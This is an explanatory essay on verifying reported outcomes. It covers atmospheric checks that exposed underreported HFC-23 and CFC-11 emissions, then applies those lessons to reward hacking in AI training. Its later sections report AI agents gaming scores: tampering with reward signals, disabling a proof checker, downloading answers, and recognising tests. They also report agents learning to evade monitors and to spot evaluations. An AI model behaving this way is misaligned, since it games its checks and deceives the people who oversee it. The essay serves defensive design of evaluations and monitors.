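Satellites above coal plants and portable analysers in cars check individual sources. For some gases, scientists can also check the total for the whole world without visiting a single factory. They measure how much of the gas is in the air and how fast the amount is growing, and then calculate how much people must have emitted:

emissions = yearly growth + amount in the air ÷ lifetime

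The second term accounts for the gas that breaks down during the year. The method works especially well for HFC-23, the waste gas from refrigerant plants, because it has hardly any natural sources. It also lasts about 228 years in the atmosphere, so nearly everything factories release accumulates.

Stanley, Say and colleagues (2020), in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions*, used readings from remote stations in Ireland, California, Barbados, American Samoa and Tasmania. In 2018, the air contained 31.1 parts per trillion of HFC-23, and the figure was growing by 1.1 a year. One part per trillion across the atmosphere is about 12,400 tonnes of the gas, so the atmosphere held about 386,000 tonnes and was gaining about 13,600 a year. HFC-23 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 228 years, so about 1,700 tonnes were also being lost each year. Adding the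 growth and the loss gives emissions of about 15,300 tonnes a year.

Stanley and colleagues estimated 15,900 ± 900 tonnes using a model that divides the atmosphere into 12 boxes and allows for air moving between them. The simple sum comes close because the gas has time to mix around the world.

To locate emissions, scientists need a station downwind of the likely sources. *A rise in HFC-23 emissions from eastern Asia since 2015* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used one on a cliff on the South Korean island of Jeju, which receives clean air from the ocean at some times and polluted air from China and Korea at others. Whenever the concentration rose above the clean background, the researchers used weather data to trace the air's path over the previous 20 days. They then adjusted a map of estimated emissions until it predicted the observed rises as closely as possible.

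A factory cannot defeat this method by recalibrating its own meter, because the stations belong to other people and are hundreds or thousands of kilometres away. But the method cannot distinguish between factories in the same area, and it works poorly in regions that no station covers.

### CFC-11 production that should have stopped

This kind of monitoring exposed a violation of the Montreal Protocol involving CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. Countries had agreed to stop producing it by 2010, apart from a few exempt uses, so emissions should have kept falling as the remaining gas leaked out of old foam and equipment. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions had increased instead.

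Later studies used stations in eastern Asia to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and acted against illegal production and use, and emissions from the region then fell. The fall was in real emissions, which the scientists had measured without relying on anyone's reports.

The timing suggests that enforcement caused much of the decline, but no comparison region shows what would have happened without it. Producers might also have stopped because the publicity made them easier to catch. The atmospheric readings had traced the problem to a particular region, but people on the ground still had to find the factories.

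### HFC-23 emissions that reports missed

Detection has achieved less for HFC-23. CDM credits had paid some plants to destroy the gas, but those payments had ended by 2014. China then introduced its own programme and reported destroying 45 percent of the HFC-23 from its refrigerant plants in 2015, 93 percent in 2016 and 98 percent in 2017. India ordered its producers to destroy all of theirs from October 2016.

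If these measures had worked as reported, global emissions would have fallen by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017, to 2,400 tonnes. The 2017 estimate from air samples was 12,500 tonnes higher. In 2018, emissions reached 15,900 tonnes, the most recorded up to then. Stanley and colleagues calculate that the gap from 2015 to 2017 was equivalent to 309 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about Spain's total greenhouse gas emissions in a year.

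Park and colleagues concluded that the known plants in eastern China had probably failed to destroy as much HFC-23 as they reported, or had measured the destruction inaccurately. They thought it unlikely that these plants had destroyed their gas as claimed while secret factories released more. Secret factories in the region would have had to make about 977,000 tonnes of the refrigerant HCFC-22 between 2015 and 2019, more than the known plants there made in 2018. Some of that refrigerant would have leaked, but the amount of HCFC-22 in the air was consistent with official production records. The HFC-23 also seemed to come from areas with known plants.

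This failure differed from the one crediting had caused. A plant that must destroy HFC-23 at its own expense gains nothing by making more, but it can save money by switching off the incinerator and reporting that it is still running.

*Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (Adam, Western and colleagues, 2024) extended the record to 2023. Emissions peaked at 17,300 tonnes in 2019 and fell to about 14,000 in 2023, still five times the 2,800 tonnes that countries had reported for 2021, the latest year with complete reports. China reported about 1,100 tonnes for 2021, but the estimate for eastern China alone was 3,500 tonnes higher.

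Adam and colleagues also considered sources that official reports might have missed, such as atmospheric reactions and the manufacture of other chemicals. Adding the highest published estimates for these to the reported emissions gives only 4,600 tonnes for 2021, while the air samples implied 15,500. Either refrigerant plants release far more than they report, or scientists have badly underestimated another source.

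About 8,300 tonnes of HFC-23 emissions in 2023 came from outside eastern Asia, and existing stations can trace only a small part of that to particular places. The stations don't cover India or Russia well enough to check their reports. India reported no HFC-23 emissions in 2021 and 2022, although it has several HCFC-22 plants.

Publicity about the gap may partly explain the decline since 2019, but the decline also coincides with the start of the Kigali Amendment's requirement to destroy HFC-23, and nobody can separate their effects. Even so, five years after scientists first had evidence of record emissions, most of the gas that countries claimed to have eliminated was still entering the atmosphere.

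Scientists detected the CFC-11 and HFC-23 emissions with similar methods, and partly at the same stations, so measurement quality does not explain why CFC-11 emissions fell so much more. The law may be part of the reason. Any factory found producing CFC-11 for foam was breaking the law, but making HCFC-22 is legal for many purposes, so an inspector has to establish whether a plant's incinerator has been properly destroying the HFC-23 byproduct all year. Governments had also reported near-total destruction of HFC-23 and would have had to admit that their own figures were wrong.

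### Enforcement, stakes and political will

Every clear fall in real pollution in these cases involved a credible threat of punishment. In the year before the auditor experiment, the Gujarat regulator had cut off utilities at about a tenth of the factories. In Surat, it closed a plant in the market's first period. Crediting the auditors or monitors with the whole effect would be a mistake, because the trial of monitors without penalties found no fall in pollution.

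The two Gujarat experiments randomly assigned factories to groups that faced the same regulator, so the regulator's strictness cannot explain the difference between the groups. The same reforms might still have achieved much less under a weak regulator. Gujarat's regulator let economists check its auditors and redesign its rules, so it probably cared more about accurate data than most regulators do.

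The evidence from China's automatic monitors also holds up fairly well. Political will usually changes over months or years, so it can't easily explain a jump in readings on the day each city switched to them. But the central government wanted accurate data and had the power to impose the monitors on local officials who may not have wanted it. A national government that prefers flattering figures would have little reason to install them. The Acid Rain Program, Joint Implementation and the two atmospheric cases had no comparison group, so differences in enforcement could explain much of what happened in them.

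The sums at stake were also small in both Gujarat experiments. An average plant in Surat emitted about 1,000 kilograms a month, so at 10 rupees a kilogram, permits for all its emissions would cost 10,000 rupees (around $140) a month. Control plants spent an average of $350,000 a year on electricity. Few managers would risk a fine or closure to save some of the permit cost.

Carbon markets can involve far larger sums. The hypothetical refrigerant plant that gained $17.55 million a year by doubling its waste rate could spend 1 percent of that on a bribe, nearly 200 times an auditor's fee in Gujarat. A bonus of a few hundred dollars for accuracy would be unlikely to stop an auditor from accepting it. Larger stakes call for more frequent checks and heavier penalties, but neither experiment shows how frequent or how heavy they would need to be.

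### Which failures each feature addresses

None of these features can establish what emissions would have been without a project. A cap makes that baseline unnecessary, but only for polluters whose own emissions a regulator can meter. The other features make it harder to falsify a measurement or a report, but they would not correct an inflated baseline.

| Feature | Effect on reports | Effect on real pollution | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
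|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors with repeat readings | False compliance fell by about 80% | Fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in water | Invented or lenient reports | Cleaning up for announced visits |
| Automatic reporting | Reported PM10 rose by 35% | Not shown | Altered records | Tampering with the instrument or the air it samples |
| High values for missing data | More complete records in Surat | Not measured separately | Switching off a monitor at dirty times | False readings while the monitor is on |
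| Metering with a cap and fines | Metered emissions fell by 20–30% | Probably fell, if plants did not tamper with the monitors | Inflated project baselines and self-selection | Leakage outside the cap, and tampering |
| Atmospheric check on the total | Revealed HFC-23 emissions five times the reported level | CFC-11 fell after enforcement; HFC-23 fell by about a fifth from its peak, for uncertain reasons | False totals and hidden sources | Identifying the factory, and regions without stations |

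## Which of these protections carry over to AI objectives

### Scoring that the agent cannot reach

Factories could not choose their assigned auditors in Gujarat or interfere with the atmospheric stations. AI developers can make scoring similarly independent by running it on a separate machine and withholding some of the tests from the agent. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), restricting agents' access to files and the scoring system, along with other measures, cut the rate of gaming from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents still completed about 83 percent of their tasks.

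Withholding tests can also deprive the agent of information it needs. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but made the models worse at ordinary tasks. Letting the models read the tests but not change them restored their performance, though some still wrote code that recognised particular tests. A heating agent, similarly, can't control a building without temperature readings.

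*Omokage* (2026), which studies how AI agents write fast GPU programs, hides the scoring code and some of the test problems. But hidden tests do not catch everything. *EvilGenie* (2025) withholds 30 percent of its tests, up to ten, and reports that agents often combine a genuine solution with a shortcut and so pass many of the hidden tests too.

*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that earned full marks even though the scoring ran separately. One, asked to prove a theorem, submitted work that switched off part of the proof checker. The other, asked to work out which telecom records belonged together, downloaded the answers from a public website. Zheng and colleagues found that a separate scoring environment removes most of the exposure in four of their seven categories of weakness. None of the six isolation methods they examined could fix a poorly chosen test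 of success, just as sealing a meter cannot correct an inflated baseline.

### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

Most reinforcement learning research assumes that an agent cannot alter its feedback. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world where it can. The agent should collect apples, but the program stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can move. An agent trained in the standard way tampered with the blocks in 78 percent of episodes. Its average true score was 1.0, compared with 14.8 for an agent whose reward did not pass through the blocks.

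Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, left the blocks within the agent's reach and tried to remove its incentive to move them. At each step, the agent independently picks two actions, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. Training uses only that rating.

As an invented example, suppose the supervisor rates collecting an apple at 5 and moving a block at 0, but moving a block adds 10 to whatever rating the program is storing. In standard training, moving a block earns 0 + 10 = 10, which beats the apple's 5. With decoupling, the extra 10 is added whenever the agent moves a block, whichever action it asked about. On average this raises both ratings equally, so the apple stays 5 points ahead.

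The best decoupled agent scored 13.7 and tampered in 6 percent of episodes, the same rate as the agent with the secure reward. A similar agent that asked about the action it had just taken tampered in 18 percent.

The method assumes that tampering shifts every rating by the same amount. If an agent could raise only the rating for moving blocks, decoupling would not protect the supervisor. A bigger problem for physical objectives is that someone has to rate an action without seeing its results, because a meter cannot record the energy that an untried plan would have used. Grounded rewards were supposed to replace this kind of human prejudgement. In these experiments, the supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards, and a person would probably make more mistakes.

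### Several sensors at once

A second sensor helps if the agent fails to fool it, or if the attempt leaves traces. Roger and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to tell genuine good results from faked ones. They gave it a simple set of examples in which every measurement was correct, and a harder set in which some measurements were false but not labelled as such. Besides the diamond vault, they used stories about an AI system with a profit target, edited texts, and short programs with tests. In the stories, an auditor checks the bank's website, phones the bank and studies the transactions.

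One technique learned from cases in which the measurements disagreed, on the theory that failed tampering often causes such disagreement. It beat simpler methods on three of the four data sets. No technique beat them on the fourth, the programs, which is the closest of the four to a problem developers already face. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about how close the best methods came to perfect detection on the diamond data.

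Roger and colleagues did not train any agent to evade their detectors. Uesato and colleagues had earlier done this with a tampering detector that caught all the tampering by a previously unseen agent. When they trained a new agent with a penalty based on the detector, it eventually tampered undetected in 46 percent of episodes. Later work, such as *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), instead tests whether an output depends on the same mechanisms inside the model as a set of trusted examples.

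The sensors also have to fail independently. If an agent can edit files on a server, three energy meters that send their readings through that server offer little more protection than one.

### Secret, random and delayed checks

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) recommends making a measurement harder to anticipate by keeping the metric secret, choosing parts of it at random, or settling the details after the work is finished. It also recommends using several metrics, though this adds little if people can exploit all of them in the same way.

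Each method has drawbacks. People gradually work out a secret metric by seeing what earns rewards. Settling the details afterwards delays feedback and gives the evaluator room for favouritism. Randomness weakens the link between good work and reward. People may also find these methods unfair and lose motivation, which is less of a concern with a model in training. But a model that receives thousands of rewards can learn a secret metric much faster than an employee who gets one bonus a year.

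Random checks need a penalty large enough to make up for the cases they miss. If gaming earns 10 extra points and a check catches it 5 percent of the time, the penalty has to exceed 190 points before gaming loses on average. A developer can set the penalty that high, whereas a regulator may face a legal maximum. But a penalty that large would do great damage whenever a check wrongly flagged honest work.

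Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide evidence that unpredictability helps. They trained a small language model on coding tasks while a monitor penalised gaming. Some monitors were realistic detectors, and others were simulations that took the correct verdicts and reversed some at random. Simulated monitors with 70 or 90 percent accuracy worked at least as well as realistic monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. The model can learn to exploit a realistic monitor's mistakes because the monitor tends to repeat them, whereas random mistakes have no pattern to learn.

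Random checks are less useful if the agent can tell when it is being checked. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, point to evidence that leading models can recognise evaluations, and compare the risk to Volkswagen's software, which detected emissions tests. They recommend an expiry date for every major evaluation framework because they expect all metrics to lose value as developers optimise for them. They also want evaluators to report several metrics separately rather than combine them. Separate scores would help people who review an agent, but reinforcement learning usually needs a single number, so a designer still has to decide how to weight the metrics.

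### Why nearly every proxy is open to gaming

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy "unhackable" if no change in behaviour can raise the proxy's expected score while lowering the expected true reward. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner.

A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's plan either includes a room or leaves it out. It ignores the kitchen, but it never ranks two plans in the opposite order from the owner.

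This stops being true if the robot can act at random. If it cleans only the attic, and only half the time, it earns an average of 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen, it earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching from the kitchen plan to the attic plan would therefore raise its proxy reward and lower its true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that the problem is general. If an agent can follow any policy, including random ones, a proxy that distinguishes between policies is unhackable only if it ranks them all as the true reward does. This is because the agent can blend behaviours in any proportion. If the proxy and the true reward give two outcomes different relative weights, some change in the blend raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Restricting the agent to near-optimal policies does not avoid the problem.

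The proof covers simplified environments with a finite number of states and actions, but it does not depend on how the reward is computed, so it applies even to a perfectly accurate energy meter. An owner who cares even slightly about comfort doesn't rank policies by energy use alone, so some change in the agent's behaviour would lower the meter reading and leave the owner worse off.

A hackable proxy may still be safe in practice, because the agent may never find the harmful policy. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition of hackability is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only mismatch is an excellent policy that scores poorly, such as a dishwashing robot solving climate change instead of washing dishes. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts optimising a proxy as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than under a base policy, such as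 typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy can avoid reward hacking by that looser definition. For a heating agent, the natural base policy is the building's old thermostat schedule.

### Limits on how far to pursue a proxy

Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers have to restrict the policies an agent can use, limit how hard it optimises, or find an alternative to optimising rewards. Manheim similarly suggests rewarding people or systems for reaching a target rather than for scoring as high as possible. The caps on HFC-23 credits applied this idea by paying nothing for waste above past levels.

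A cap on reward removes the incentive to push a measurement to extremes. If a heating agent's reward stops rising at a 20 percent saving, the agent gains nothing by freezing the building to reach 40 percent, but it can still fake the 20 percent. A limit can also become a target. Manheim cites airlines that schedule crews as close as possible to the maximum legal working hours.

A developer can limit how often an agent games its objective if a program can count each instance. Osei proved that in the cleaning gridworld described earlier, the sensor-based score always equals the dirt delivered to the bin plus the dirt that the agent hid or never delivered. If the program allows at most one such failure, a score of 3 guarantees at least two real deliveries. The program must detect every failure for this guarantee to hold, which is easy in a 25-square grid and much harder in a building.

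### Advantages that developers have over regulators

A developer can save a copy of an agent, change one thing and run it again. Wong and colleagues ran each of their experiments ten times, varying the order of the training data. The Gujarat experiment, by contrast, needed 473 factories and two years to compare two ways of employing auditors.

*Gaia2* (2026) describes an exploit that was quickly repaired. During training, an agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the AI judge and earned the agent undeserved rewards. The developers added a check on message style and trained again, and the exploit did not return.

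Developers can also keep better records than most inspectors see. Zheng and colleagues collected evidence from the computers running an evaluation, such as which files reached the scoring program. This evidence let them determine with 96 percent accuracy whether an agent had actually exploited a weakness, compared with 36 percent for a detector that used only the transcript.

AI developers can search for loopholes before training starts, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". Zhong and colleagues automated this search in their 2026 study of benchmark loopholes, using three AI agents. One attacks the scoring program, one repairs it, and one checks that an honest solution still passes. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that repairs based on attacks by weaker models also protected against stronger ones. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that when a language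 model's developers searched for exploits in this way, they found many that they had not seen during training.

All of this is easier with software than with physical equipment, because a developer can attack a copy of a scoring program thousands of times but can't repeat last winter in a real office building.

### Disadvantages, including lessons in concealment

Training also finds loopholes much faster than people do. To game a test, a firm's employees must understand it, find a way around it and carry out the plan. Gasser and colleagues point out that people often ignore even obvious ways to improve a score, whereas a model can adapt to its evaluation without human involvement. Regulators revise rules slowly by comparison. DuPont warned the CDM's rule-writers about the waste rate in 2004, but the 1 percent limit did not come until 2011.

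A fine may lead managers at other companies to obey the law once they read about it, but a penalty in training changes a model only after the model has tried to game its objective and a monitor has flagged the attempt. A regulator can still fine the developer, which gives the developer a reason to improve the checks.

A penalty for detected gaming may also teach the model to avoid detection. Wong and colleagues found that their model learned to evade highly accurate monitors. Stronger and more frequent penalties suppressed more gaming but increased the pressure to evade. When flagged attempts were discarded instead of penalised, the model stopped altering its internal activity to evade one type of monitor, but it could still exploit mistakes that monitor already made. In some tests, better monitor designs reduced gaming to its level before training. Wong and colleagues concluded that no method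 fully solved the problem without affecting performance.

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), adjusting the reward according to a monitor's output kept gaming low in all three training runs. Building a penalty into the training objective was less reliable.

A lack of alarms from a monitor is weak evidence of good behaviour. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) found the same low readings in runs with little gaming and in runs that were almost entirely gaming. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that training on a flawed reward can also make a model's written reasoning less informative, so monitors miss more of the gaming. Developers therefore need at least one check that never influences training, so that the model has no chance to learn to satisfy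 it.

### An agent that saves energy in a building

Suppose an owner pays an AI agent to cut an office building's energy use. The design below is an illustration, and all its figures are invented.

| Part | Choice | Remaining loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Meter | The utilities' electricity and gas meters, with the reward calculated on a separate machine | A fault that makes a meter read low, which the agent has no reason to report |
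| Boundary | All fuel and power that enters the building, including diesel for the generator | Employees who work from home and heat their own houses |
| Baseline | The old thermostat schedule, in randomly chosen weeks | Leaving the building cold or its equipment in poor condition for the old schedule |
| Comfort | 20 to 24°C in every occupied room, or no reward for that day | Draughts, humidity and noise, or warm air aimed at a sensor |
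| Audit | Portable thermometers in random rooms on random days | Discomfort that a thermometer cannot detect |

The agent can adjust heating, cooling and ventilation but cannot send messages, so it cannot persuade a manager to excuse a bad reading. It also cannot edit the temperature records or decide which rooms count as occupied. Kumar and colleagues warn that tampering becomes harder to avoid when the feedback depends on things the agent must handle to do its job. That makes the temperature sensors the weakest point, since the agent has to control the air around them.

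Every Monday, a random draw decides whether the agent or the old schedule runs the building that week, with 26 weeks for each over the year. If the old schedule averages 50 megawatt-hours a week and the agent 42, the estimated saving is 8. If chance typically moves a week's total by about 5 megawatt-hours, the standard error is

5 × √(2 ÷ 26) ≈ 1.4 megawatt-hours

so luck is an unlikely explanation for the saving. The agent cannot inflate a forecast, because there isn't one. But it could let the walls cool on Sunday night, so that the old schedule would use extra energy to reheat them if it won the draw. Leaving Mondays out of the calculation would remove most of this advantage. It would not stop the agent from neglecting a filter for months.

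The comfort rule is a fixed limit because a penalty would let the agent trade discomfort for energy savings. If the agent lost 1 point for an hour in a cold room and gained 2 for the energy saved, it would choose the cold room every time. The agent can also report, without penalty, that it cannot save energy within the limit. In *ImpossibleBench*, offering models a similar option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54 to 9 percent on one set of tasks, though it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

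For each audit, a technician places thermometers in five of the building's 80 rooms. If the agent keeps eight rooms cold while the sensors in those rooms read warm, one visit has a 58 percent chance of missing all eight, and six visits have a 4 percent chance of missing them every time. The owner uses the results to decide whether to keep the agent and never includes them in its reward.

The random weeks can also reveal some leakage. If the agent makes the building unpleasant enough to keep people at home, attendance should be lower in the agent's weeks than in the others. The owner could see this from door counts but could not tell how much energy those people used at home.

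The design's main weakness is that it is slow. A year of alternating weeks produces one trustworthy estimate of the saving, and training by trial and error needs many more. The developer would probably have to train the agent in a simulated building, where it could learn to exploit errors in the simulation. The developer would then use the meters in the real building mainly to test the finished agent.
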